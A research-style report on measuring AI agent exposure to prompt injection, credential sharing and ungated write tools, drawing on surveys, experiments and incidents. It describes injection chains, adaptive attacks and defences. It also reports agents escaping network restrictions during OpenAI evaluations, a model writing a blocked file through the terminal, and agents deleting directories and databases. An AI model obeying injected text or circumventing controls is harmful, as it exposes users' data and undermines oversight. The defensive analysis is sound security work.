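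A check that stops 89% of single attempts may stop a smaller share of agents that keep trying. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts about 30% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer that catches one version of an attack will probably catch the next.

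Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the claim that auto mode is safer than clicking through prompts, but less strongly than it seems to, because people choose the mode to suit the task and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged three times as often, such harm would be more common across all auto mode sessions, despite the lower percentage among flagged ones.

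Which actions the reviewer checks matters as much as how accurately it judges them. In the design described in Anthropic's earlier post, edits to files inside the project folder skip the reviewer because a developer can undo them through version control. This is reasonable for source code, but if the folder holds a price list that the company's website reads live, the agent has an ungated write tool even in auto mode.

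### Counting an approval as a gate

The earlier definition of a gate includes human approval, and this evidence doesn't justify dropping human approval altogether. Almost all of the evidence comes from programmers who face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. A finance manager who sees five refund requests, each with the customer's name and the amount, has an easier job. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read what they are approving when there is less of it and it makes sense to them.

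A cautious organisation can record each gate's type in its inventory and calculate the overlap count twice, with and without human approvals as gates. Suppose 80 agents that read outside content have a write tool with no gate, and another 70 have write tools protected only by a person's approval. The overlap count then ranges from 80, if approvals count as gates, to 150, if they don't. The organisation should do the same for automated reviewers, since their protection also depends on judgement.

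Even the generous count should exclude some approvals. A tool is ungated if the agent's user can switch the approval prompt off or has a standing rule that already approves the tool. A prompt that an administrator has locked on can still count. The inventory should therefore record the settings actually in force, because a product's defaults are a poor guide to the settings of a user who has run 750 sessions.

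For the remaining approvals, the organisation can copy Anthropic's experiment and plant harmless but wrong-looking requests among the real ones. If reviewers refuse 40 out of 50, the refusal rate is 80%, with a 95% range of about 67% to 89%. That range is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish a working approval process from one that stops 14% of such requests.

### What a "yes" means in a survey

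Surveys are the main public evidence on shared credentials, which tool catalogues and Anthropic's records do not show. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

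Of the respondents, 43% said their agents typically act through a shared or generic service account, 52% said an application or workload identity, 36% said the agent's own identity, and 31% said a human's identity, and 12% weren't sure. These figures total 174%, so many respondents chose several answers. For example, a company that gives 95 agents their own identities and runs five through a shared account could be counted in both the 36% and the 43%.

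When asked separately how an agent's access is typically determined, 11% named a shared or generic account, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% the agent's own permissions. Identity and access aren't quite the same thing, but the gap between 43% and 11% suggests that many companies use shared accounts without relying on them for most decisions about access.

Large fleets make a "yes" more likely even when the practice is rare. Omdia, a research firm, surveyed 400 security leaders and found that they were involved in 22 agent projects each on average, according to TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents*. If each project had an independent 2.5% chance of using a shared account, then

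$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{22} \approx 43\%$$

of companies would have at least one. So 43% of companies is compatible with 2.5% of projects. It is also compatible with a much higher share, if companies that use shared accounts use them for nearly everything.

The survey's answer options also don't match the definition of a shared credential used here. A service account that one agent shares with a backup script would count as shared in the survey, but not in the credential-reach count, which requires two deployed agents. If an employee runs two agents under one login, the company would answer "a human user's identity", even though the agents share a credential.

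A larger survey shows how the number of agents a company runs can make a careful company look careless. Postman, which makes software for building APIs, questioned nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about a third give every agent its own identity. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better at keeping inventories and naming owners, but 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies.

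The organised companies also run many more agents. If every project were equally likely to share a credential, running only about 2.2 times as many projects would explain the whole difference. These companies could easily be safer per agent and still answer "yes" more often. Postman's researchers add that executives are over-represented in this group and may not know what their teams do day to day.

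### Injections and old keys

Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half were developers and half worked in IT or security. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 47% of the developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content.

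This is one of the few public figures on how many people have met something like prompt injection at work, but it is rough. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a ready-made statement, and people tend to agree with such statements. The wording also covers events with no attacker, such as a coding agent following instructions embedded in a project and installing a package nobody wanted. Tests and experiments count too, and only 46% of the developers run agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

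The 47% is also compatible with the very low success rates of attacks on recent models, because it covers everything that has ever happened to a developer, including with older models. If a developer's agents had read 10,000 outside pages, and one page in 16,000 caused an unintended action, the developer would have a 46% chance of having seen at least one such action. The survey therefore can't show what share of agents are easy to manipulate, or how often an injection succeeds.

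The 1Password survey bears more directly on inventories. A third of the IT and security respondents didn't know how many agents or other machine identities their company had, so they can't say much about what share of their agents has excessive access.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals about credentials more generally. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) reports that only 8% of organisations replace more than 75% of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59% replace fewer than half. SANS's headline was that 92% fail to rotate their credentials, but that figure includes the 15% who don't know their rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. If the bands don't overlap, it also includes about 18% who replace between half and three quarters, and who shouldn't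 be counted as failing to rotate.

Rotation limits how long a stolen key remains useful, but it doesn't reduce the credential-reach count, because two agents that share an account still share it after the key changes. The figures also cover all machine credentials, including those of ordinary scripts, so they are only background evidence about agents.

The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that no single control on agents, such as approvals, audit trails or sandboxing, was in use at more than 40% of organisations. The share with at least one control could be higher, because different organisations may use different controls. Three controls, each used by 40%, could together cover every organisation.

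The figures for human approval differ for similar reasons. Nearly 40% of organisations in the SANS survey require human approval for agents' actions, while 53% in Baron's survey use it for high-impact or sensitive actions. Neither figure can confirm or refute Anthropic's 73%, because that is a share of calls rather than of organisations.

### Sponsors and respondents

Like Aembit, the identity vendors Strata Identity and Oasis Security paid the Cloud Security Alliance for surveys. Strata commissioned its survey in September and October 2025. The alliance announced Oasis's survey, *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security*, in a January 2026 press release, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026). All three vendors sell products for the problems that the surveys found.

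A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, by choosing which problems to ask about and then simplifying the answers in its publicity. In Baron's report, 32% could distinguish "very clearly" between the actions of agents and humans. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), presents the other 68% as unable to tell them apart clearly, grouping anyone who chose a milder answer with those who can't do it at all. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them.

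SANS says its sponsors had no role in designing the survey or analysing the data, which removes one source of bias but doesn't make the sample representative. About 85% of its respondents were in the United States, and people who answer a survey on identity threats probably think about them more than most. The usual margin of error, about 6 percentage points for Baron's 43%, accounts for chance but not for who chose to take part.

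A finding deserves more trust when surveys with different sponsors and respondents agree on it, and the best example is inventories. In Strata Identity's survey (2026), 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and in Postman's much larger survey, fewer than a quarter kept any list. Both firms have something to sell, and their questions differ, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most organisations couldn't calculate the exposure counts today. The surveys show no similar agreement on what share of agents use shared credentials.

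### Security vendors' customer data

Vendors that scan their customers' systems can count agents directly, which the surveys cannot do. Token Security reports that 41% of chatbots with access to external tools can both read and write, and that 51% of the external actions set up for chatbots use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. It also reports that 68.6% of the agents in its customers' systems run on employees' own machines with those employees' credentials.

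The 41% is close to the figure an organisation needs because it is a share of agents. But it doesn't show which chatbots read outsiders' text or which of their write tools have a gate, so it can't be turned into an overlap count. The 51% is a share of external actions, and one chatbot may have ten of them. A hard-coded key also isn't necessarily shared.

Token Security doesn't give the dates or the number of customers, so readers can't tell whether a few large companies dominate the results. If one customer had 5,000 chatbots and 40 others had 50 each, the large customer would account for 71% of the total and largely determine every percentage. The customers also aren't a random sample, since a company that pays for agent security may have more agents than most or may have already had a security scare.

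Token Security's headline also differs from its text. At the top of the page, the company says 22% of local agents have direct access to "production data". Further down, the same figure refers to data sources, which include databases, knowledge bases and online data services. An agent that can search the staff handbook would qualify. To count that agent as exposed, an organisation would need to know who can edit the handbook and whether the agent can change anything after reading it.

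## Experiments on whether the counted features predict compromise

An overlap count is useful if the agents in it are easier for an attacker to use for harm than those outside it. For prompt injection, this is partly true by definition, because the attacker needs an agent with both an outside feed and a write tool. Only experiments can show how often attacks on such agents succeed, and whether that depends more on the agent's tools or on its model.

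### Ten combinations of real tools

Zhao and colleagues, who sorted 12,230 public tools by ability, also tried to make some of them leak data. They built ten chains, each with one tool that takes in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. They planted hidden instructions where the first tool would pick them up, then gave the coding application Cursor a routine request, with approval prompts switched off. They ran each chain ten times.

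Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten runs, but only 36 of the 100 individual runs leaked data. Leaking at least once in ten runs is an easy threshold to reach, since a chain that leaks in only 20% of runs has an 89% chance of reaching it.

Every chain had all three parts of Willison's trifecta, but the number of leaks ranged from zero to eight. The chain that never leaked combined tools for scraping web pages, reading work plans and naming music collections. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unrelated tools are harder to combine, because little prompts the model to go from one to the next. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A chain whose three tools all came from one Microsoft 365 email server leaked three times, while one that combined a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked eight times.

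The trial shows that the trifecta was usually enough for a leak with the model Cursor chose. It had no comparison group of chains missing part of the trifecta, so it can't show how much an extra tool of any kind adds to the risk.

### The same tools with different models

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues kept the chain the same (fetch a web page, read a file, send an email) and varied the model and the client, the application that runs the agent. They tried three wordings of the attack and ran each combination five times. Their results add up to the following totals for each model.

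| Model | Runs that leaked data |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 (15%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |

The tools were the same throughout, so these differences come from the models and the software around them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed all 75 runs, but a model that leaked 4% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. An attacker might also find a fourth wording that works.

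The client made a large difference to one model, GPT-4.1, which leaked in 9 of 15 runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 3 of 60 in the other four clients. Knowing only which model an agent uses is therefore a poor basis for predicting how it will behave.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They gave each of 19 models one tool, a shell in an isolated container, and hid instructions in files, settings and terminal output. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of runs with the most resistant model and 41.9% with the least. If the container were a company's real server, all 19 agents would be classified the same in the overlap count, even though their attack success rates differed by up to thirteen times.

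Some of that range comes from old or small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that few companies would now choose for an agent. But more capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was only −0.28.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents can also leak data by mistake. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office jobs in a workspace that contained fake passwords and keys. The agents had eight MCP servers, including ones for files, a database, a web browser and a shell. Nobody attacked the agents. A program searched what they wrote for exact copies of the fake secrets they had read earlier.

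The main measure excludes jobs that told the agent to copy everything, because they left it little choice about the secrets. In the remaining runs, the agent had to produce something like a summary or a script. The measure is the share of these runs in which it still carried a secret across a boundary, for example from a web page into a local file. The share was 11.5% for GPT-5.2, 13.5% for GPT-5.4, 27.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 41.3% for MiniMax M2.7.

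Where the data came from and went mattered even more. With GPT-5.4, the share was 67% for jobs that moved information from a browser to local storage and zero for jobs that moved it between files. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder because they mix secrets with ordinary text, whereas a database query can leave out the password column.

Li and colleagues compared the two influences using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The type of path alone gave 62.2% of the improvement in fit that came from using path and model together, and the model alone gave 32.0%. They warn that these percentages don't show how much of the outcome each factor caused. The percentages also depend on which paths and models the researchers chose to compare. With five nearly identical models, for example, the choice of model would have explained almost nothing.

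This result supports exposure counts less than it seems to. The agents had different jobs but the same eight servers, so a count of feeds and write tools would be the same for all of them. To use the finding, an organisation would have to record which sources each agent copies from and where it puts the results, which is more detail than the overlap count needs.

The search for exact copies misses secrets that an agent paraphrases or encodes, so the rates understate total disclosure, but they also include some mild leaks. In one job, for example, GPT-5.4 put the administrator's email address in a status report. The researchers invented all the jobs, and nobody has yet checked the rates against companies' real records.

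Better instructions reduced the leaks. A detailed prompt about what to redact cut GPT-5.4's leak rate from 13.9% to 0.3%. MiniMax M2.7's rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 50.9% to 26.9%, on a set of jobs that included the copying ones. Neither change would alter an exposure count, because instructions don't count as gates.

### Injection success rates in 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring public competition in which people try to inject instructions into AI agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as destroying data or making unintended payments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success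 rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

These rates are shares of attempts, so they also depend on who was attacking. Thousands of clumsy attempts would lower a model's rate without making it any safer. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which an outsider normally can't, but they also had to conceal the attack, which made success harder.

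By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). To test whether the problem was solved, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker from teams of AI agents that tried injections, saw how each one scored and shared notes. This attacker still reliably tricked models that had done well in earlier tests, and its success rate rose against every target as it became more capable.

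The attacker's goals in that test were harmless, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record somebody's vital signs. A model might follow such an instruction but refuse to send a stranger the payroll. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can build a harmful action from harmless-looking steps. They switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so the results don't show how often an attack on Google's finished products would succeed.

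Two other studies found similar gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with injections found on live websites, which worked on a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When a program revised each failed injection using feedback from the target, the average success rate across the agents tested rose to 79%. Some of these successes only changed the agent's answer, which doesn't require a write tool.

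*SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fixed, hand-written injection succeeded in 16% of tests on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on Claude Opus 4.8 and none on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attack that improved itself succeeded in 54%, 24% and 28% of tests, respectively. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 more than halved the success rate of the self-improving attack. A company that tested Gemini with only the fixed injection would have missed the model's vulnerability to the self-improving one.

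Adaptive attackers in these studies get far more feedback than an attacker who emails a shop and hears nothing back. That attacker could still practise on their own copy of the same product, then send the shop only the email that worked.

### Adding a check

None of these experiments removes one agent's outside feed or write tool while keeping everything else the same. A few studies add checks to an existing set-up, which is the closest available test of what a gate achieves.

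*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) compares insecure and hardened versions of servers built for email, documents and cryptocurrency. The hardened versions allowed only approved destinations, checked sensitive inputs, kept logs and had cleaner tool descriptions. A program that looks for known flaws in code found 29 problems in the insecure versions and none in the hardened ones, but the results of the attacks were less clear-cut.

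| Workflow | Attack success before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

With only 36 runs listed for each workflow, the rise for documents could be chance. The cryptocurrency result is a clearer warning, because the agent still failed half the time with a flaw count of zero. These tests used GPT-4.1-mini, so a current model would probably do better both before and after.

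In one of their smaller tests of a check, Hao and Tan hid an attacker-controlled destination in an image attachment. Before hardening, the agent sent its message there in all five runs. After hardening, the check worked as intended, and the agent still read the image and sent a message each time, but never to the attacker.

Li and colleagues tested a guard that removes known secrets when an agent tries to write them. On jobs that copy data from a browser, it cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's leak rate from 79.5% to 51.3%. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 11 to 49 percentage points. They also withdrew an earlier claim that such a guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, because they could find nothing to reproduce it.

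Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, measured the model's resistance to attacks separately from the protection provided by the application around it. Han paired five models with three agent applications, ran 900 attacks, and recorded whether the model refused, stopped partway, or complied fully. The models complied fully in 325 runs. The applications' own controls stopped 82 of those attacks, about a quarter, and the other 243 succeeded.

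The controls often failed because the model found another way to do the same thing. For example, after one application blocked the model from writing a file with its normal tool, the model wrote it through the terminal. This supports the strict rule that a check counts as a gate only if it covers every way of producing the effect. In one combination of model and application, the controls stopped every attack, even though the model was deceived each time.

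Overall, attacks succeeded in 12% of runs with one application, 24% with another and 45% with the third, although all three used the same five models. The safest application added a warning that the incoming message came from an untrusted source. When Han replaced this warning with neutral wording for one pairing, attacks succeeded in 60% of 20 runs, up from zero. Han had picked the pairing where the applications differed most, so the usual effect is probably smaller. The warning clearly affected the risk, even though it isn't a gate.

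### Many attempts at a small chance

Repeated attacks follow the same formula as randomly chosen tools. If each of $n$ independent attempts has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For the competition's most and least robust models, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% each | At 8.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
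| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The better model's seventeenfold advantage against a single attempt almost disappears over a thousand attempts. Even a model that resisted every attack in a test could be compromised over that many. Willison reported 720 attempts on recent Claude models, all of which failed, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

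Attempts on one agent are seldom independent. Suppose one injection in 200 always works on an agent and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one injection at random and sends it 1,000 times also has only a 0.5% chance of success. If the attacker instead picks a new injection at random for each of the 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 99.3%.

The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, as the adaptive tests show. If a defender notices the third strange email and blocks the sender, the remaining attempts can't succeed and the figure is too high.

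Independence also matters across a fleet. Suppose a company has 40 agents in the overlap, and an injection sent to all of them has a 0.5% chance of working on each. If the outcomes are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one agent is compromised. If the agents are so similar that they all resist or all fail, there is a 0.5% chance that all 40 are compromised. The expected number of compromised agents is 0.2 in both cases, but a successful attack compromises far more agents in the second.

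Using several models may give less protection than hoped. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

### The dispute over structure and model

Researchers disagree about whether the path data takes or the model handling it matters more. Li and colleagues conclude that the path is the better predictor of leaks. Zhao and colleagues say that an attack's success depends mainly on the model's reasoning and safety training, though they also list the available tools and how they fit together as factors. Much of this disagreement comes from how the experiments were designed. Li and colleagues compared nine types of path, while Zhao and colleagues used a single chain of tools throughout their second test, so its structure couldn't explain any of the differences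 they saw.

*Divide and Inject* (2026) varied both. It tested whether agents would piece together an injection that arrived in fragments, and reported average success rates in three working environments.

| Model | Email | GitHub | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 40.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0% | 7.4% | 0% |

Slack was the most dangerous environment for GPT-4.1 and the safest for GPT-5.6 Luna. No single ranking of environments fits both models, so neither a count of tools nor a ranking of models would predict these results alone. The percentages seem to come from only a few dozen cases each, but a gap of 89 points is too large to be chance.

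People who want counts to take account of the model can point to an example. If a company has 80 agents in the overlap, half might use a model on which 0.5% of attacks succeed and half a model on which 8.5% succeed. One attack on each agent would then succeed 3.6 times on average. Moving the 40 more vulnerable agents to the better model would cut this to 0.4 without changing the overlap count. Putting gates on the other 40 instead would halve the count but cut the expected successes only to 3.4, so a manager who looked only at the count would choose the less effective project.

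There is still a reason to count structural features: nobody knows those percentages for a real agent. They change with the client, the instructions, the attacker's skill and the date. In *SIR*, the same model scored 0% or 28% depending on the attack. An organisation can, however, quickly check whether its refund tool has a limit. A limit enforced by the payment system also holds when the model fails, whereas a better model only makes failures less frequent.

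This second argument is stronger for deciding which agents belong in the overlap, and the first for comparing agents already in it. An agent with a robust model should still be counted, because capable adaptive attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model that faced them in these studies. But the difference between 0.5% and 8.5% is too large to ignore when attackers are unskilled or make only a few attempts. The inventory should therefore record both the client and the model for each agent in the overlap, and somebody should check the entry whenever the provider replaces the model.

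## Evidence from incidents

The experiments mostly used agents that researchers had set up themselves, whereas incidents involve agents that people were relying on. Incidents also allow a simple test of the exposure counts, which is to work out what the counts would have been the day before. Few incidents are documented well enough for this, because it requires knowing what the agent read, what it could do and which credentials it held.

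### Cline's bug-report agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a second agent to their GitHub project to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run shell commands.

That agent had an outside feed and an ungated write tool, so it belonged in the overlap count from its first day. Its GitHub token could edit issues but not code. However, the temporary machine it ran on shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the keys for publishing Cline itself.

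The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) says that several messages got no useful reply, so Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the key it had left active to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. That version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

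The title *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* presents the bug-report agent as the proven way in. Khan calls that agent the most obvious path but says the attacker's actual route is unclear. The nightly job's records contain signs of a tampered cache between 31 January and 3 February. These dates fit the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, in which a suspected attacker opened and closed test issues up to 31 January. Khan's own testing doesn't explain the signs because, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan used a copy of the project.

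The result of the test depends on which day counts as "the day before". The overlap count would have included the agent in late January, but not on 16 February, the day before the rogue release. The agent had been removed by then, but the stolen key still worked. Removing an exposed agent lowers the count immediately, but the organisation also has to replace every key an attacker could already have reached through it.

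The credential-reach count would have missed the publishing keys on either day, because the nightly job is an ordinary script rather than an AI agent, and it shared a cache, not a credential, with the bug-report agent. Cline also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but the nightly job's keys could publish production versions too, so the approval didn't cover every way of publishing a production release.

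After replacing its keys, Cline checked the management page on NPM, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the one that remained. Cline now tests whether an old key has stopped working. An organisation that builds its inventory of agent credentials from a similar page could also miss some.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies gave it an access token for Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from numerous companies between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attackers did not need to manipulate the chatbot to get the tokens. They got into Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment,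 according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) gives the most detailed account from a customer. Any visitor to its website could write to the chatbot, so the agent was outside-fed. Cloudflare doesn't describe what the agent could change or send without approval, so it is unclear whether it belonged in the overlap. The token clearly gave more access than a contact form needs. It let the attackers count Cloudflare's accounts, contacts and users, and then export the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

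The credential-reach count would probably have added nothing at Cloudflare, since there is no sign that a second agent used the same token. The risk was concentrated at Salesloft, which held the tokens of hundreds of customers. Even a count of Salesloft's own agents could have missed this if each customer's chatbot had a separate token, because no two agents would have shared a credential. One break-in still exposed all the tokens. An inventory would reveal this risk only if it recorded who stores each credential as well as who uses it.

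Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, which came from a support system where customers sometimes paste credentials when asking for help. It replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious use. An agent that can read support cases can also read any tokens in them, even though a list of the agent's credentials would not include those tokens.

Narrow permissions limited one part of the theft. The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, but Larsen and colleagues say these could open only the Google accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift.

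The theft would have worked just as well against an ordinary contact form with the same token, so it is good evidence about over-broad credentials and how they are stored, but weak evidence about AI agents.

### Two demonstrated flaws

A demonstration by researchers at Salt Labs is the clearest recent example of an overlooked write tool. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, they connected Manus, a general-purpose agent, to a Gmail account and sent it emails with hidden instructions. Manus flagged a plain version to its user as malicious. When the researchers disguised the content, Manus ran code from the email while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed.

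An inventory for Manus should include its ability to run code, even when the agent is only used to summarise email. Someone who listed only what that job needs might record one outside feed and no write tools. Whether running code counts as a write tool depends on the sandbox, which somebody has to check. The warning came after the code had run, so it couldn't count as a gate.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, describe a similar problem with an assistant connected to GitHub through MCP. A malicious file in a public code repository led the assistant to send out data from private repositories through a second tool. It is safer to treat this as a demonstrated flaw than as a confirmed theft because, although they mention "attackers", they class their source as a published security advisory and name no victim.

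The overlap count would have included this assistant only if its owner had listed GitHub as a source of outside content and the tool that posts to repositories as a write tool. Both are easy to miss, because developers think of GitHub as the place where their colleagues' code is, and a tool that posts to a repository may not look like a way to send data to strangers.

### Damage without an outsider

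Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear up temporary files left by other agents. Claude was testing that the script would refuse to delete important folders. The script did refuse, but the test's own clean-up step used the same variable name and deleted Guillemot's home directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from other records.

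Content written by outsiders played no part in this incident. If the agent had no outside feed, the overlap count would have excluded it. A separate count of agents with ungated write tools would have included it, but also almost every other coding agent, so it would hardly have distinguished this one from the rest.

In another case, a developer told an agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained folders that pointed to the live files, and the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 originals, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, the agent also destroyed the version history the developer needed to restore the files. People often let agents edit files without approval because version control can undo the edits, but this works only if the agent can't reach every copy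 of the history.

Companies have had similar accidents. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent wiped one company's database in nine seconds. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

Agents can also leak secrets by reading more than they need. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file and read all of the computer's stored variables instead. It read entire configuration files over ten sessions and, according to its own output, leaked production passwords and HR tokens. If an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives whatever the agent reads, so this kind of leak doesn't need a write tool, and neither the overlap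 count nor a count of write tools would cover it.

### Gates that existed only on paper

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, which summarises a report by OWASP. Someone compiling an inventory the day before would probably have recorded the network restriction as a gate, and the counts are calculated as if every recorded gate works.

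Sometimes a recorded restriction isn't actually in place. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests because a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). Anyone listing these agents from the test plan would have recorded them as having no internet access, and a list of production agents might have omitted them.

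These were cybersecurity evaluations, so they provide little evidence of how often a support agent would break out of its restrictions. They do show that an organisation should have someone try to get past a gate before relying on it in the inventory.

| Case | Outside feed | Ungated write tool | Shared or over-broad credential | Would the counts have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's bug-report agent (real attack, probable route) | Anyone's bug reports | Shell | Narrow token, but publishing keys reachable through a shared cache | Overlap yes; credential reach would miss the publishing keys |
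| Drift chatbot at Cloudflare (real attack) | Website visitors | Unknown | Over-broad token, stored by the supplier | Not the route the attackers took |
| Manus with Gmail (demonstration) | Incoming email | Running code, unless well sandboxed | Not needed | Yes, if the inventory listed code execution |
| GitHub assistant (demonstrated flaw) | Public repositories | Tool that sent data out | Access to private repositories too | Yes, if the inventory listed both feed and tool |
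| Guillemot's coding agent (mistake) | None involved | Shell | Access to the whole home directory | Only in a separate count of write tools |
| OpenAI's test agents (escape) | None needed | Restricted on paper | Used exposed credentials | No, if the restriction counted as a gate |

### Unreported cases and missing comparisons

These cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong. By early September 2025, only 22 companies had confirmed that the Drift theft affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). Google's analyst Austin Larsen knew of more than 700 that might have been affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. If all 700 were affected, about 97% had not publicly confirmed it.

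Early accounts can also be incomplete or wrong. In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline keys. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all, but corrected this after the rogue release.

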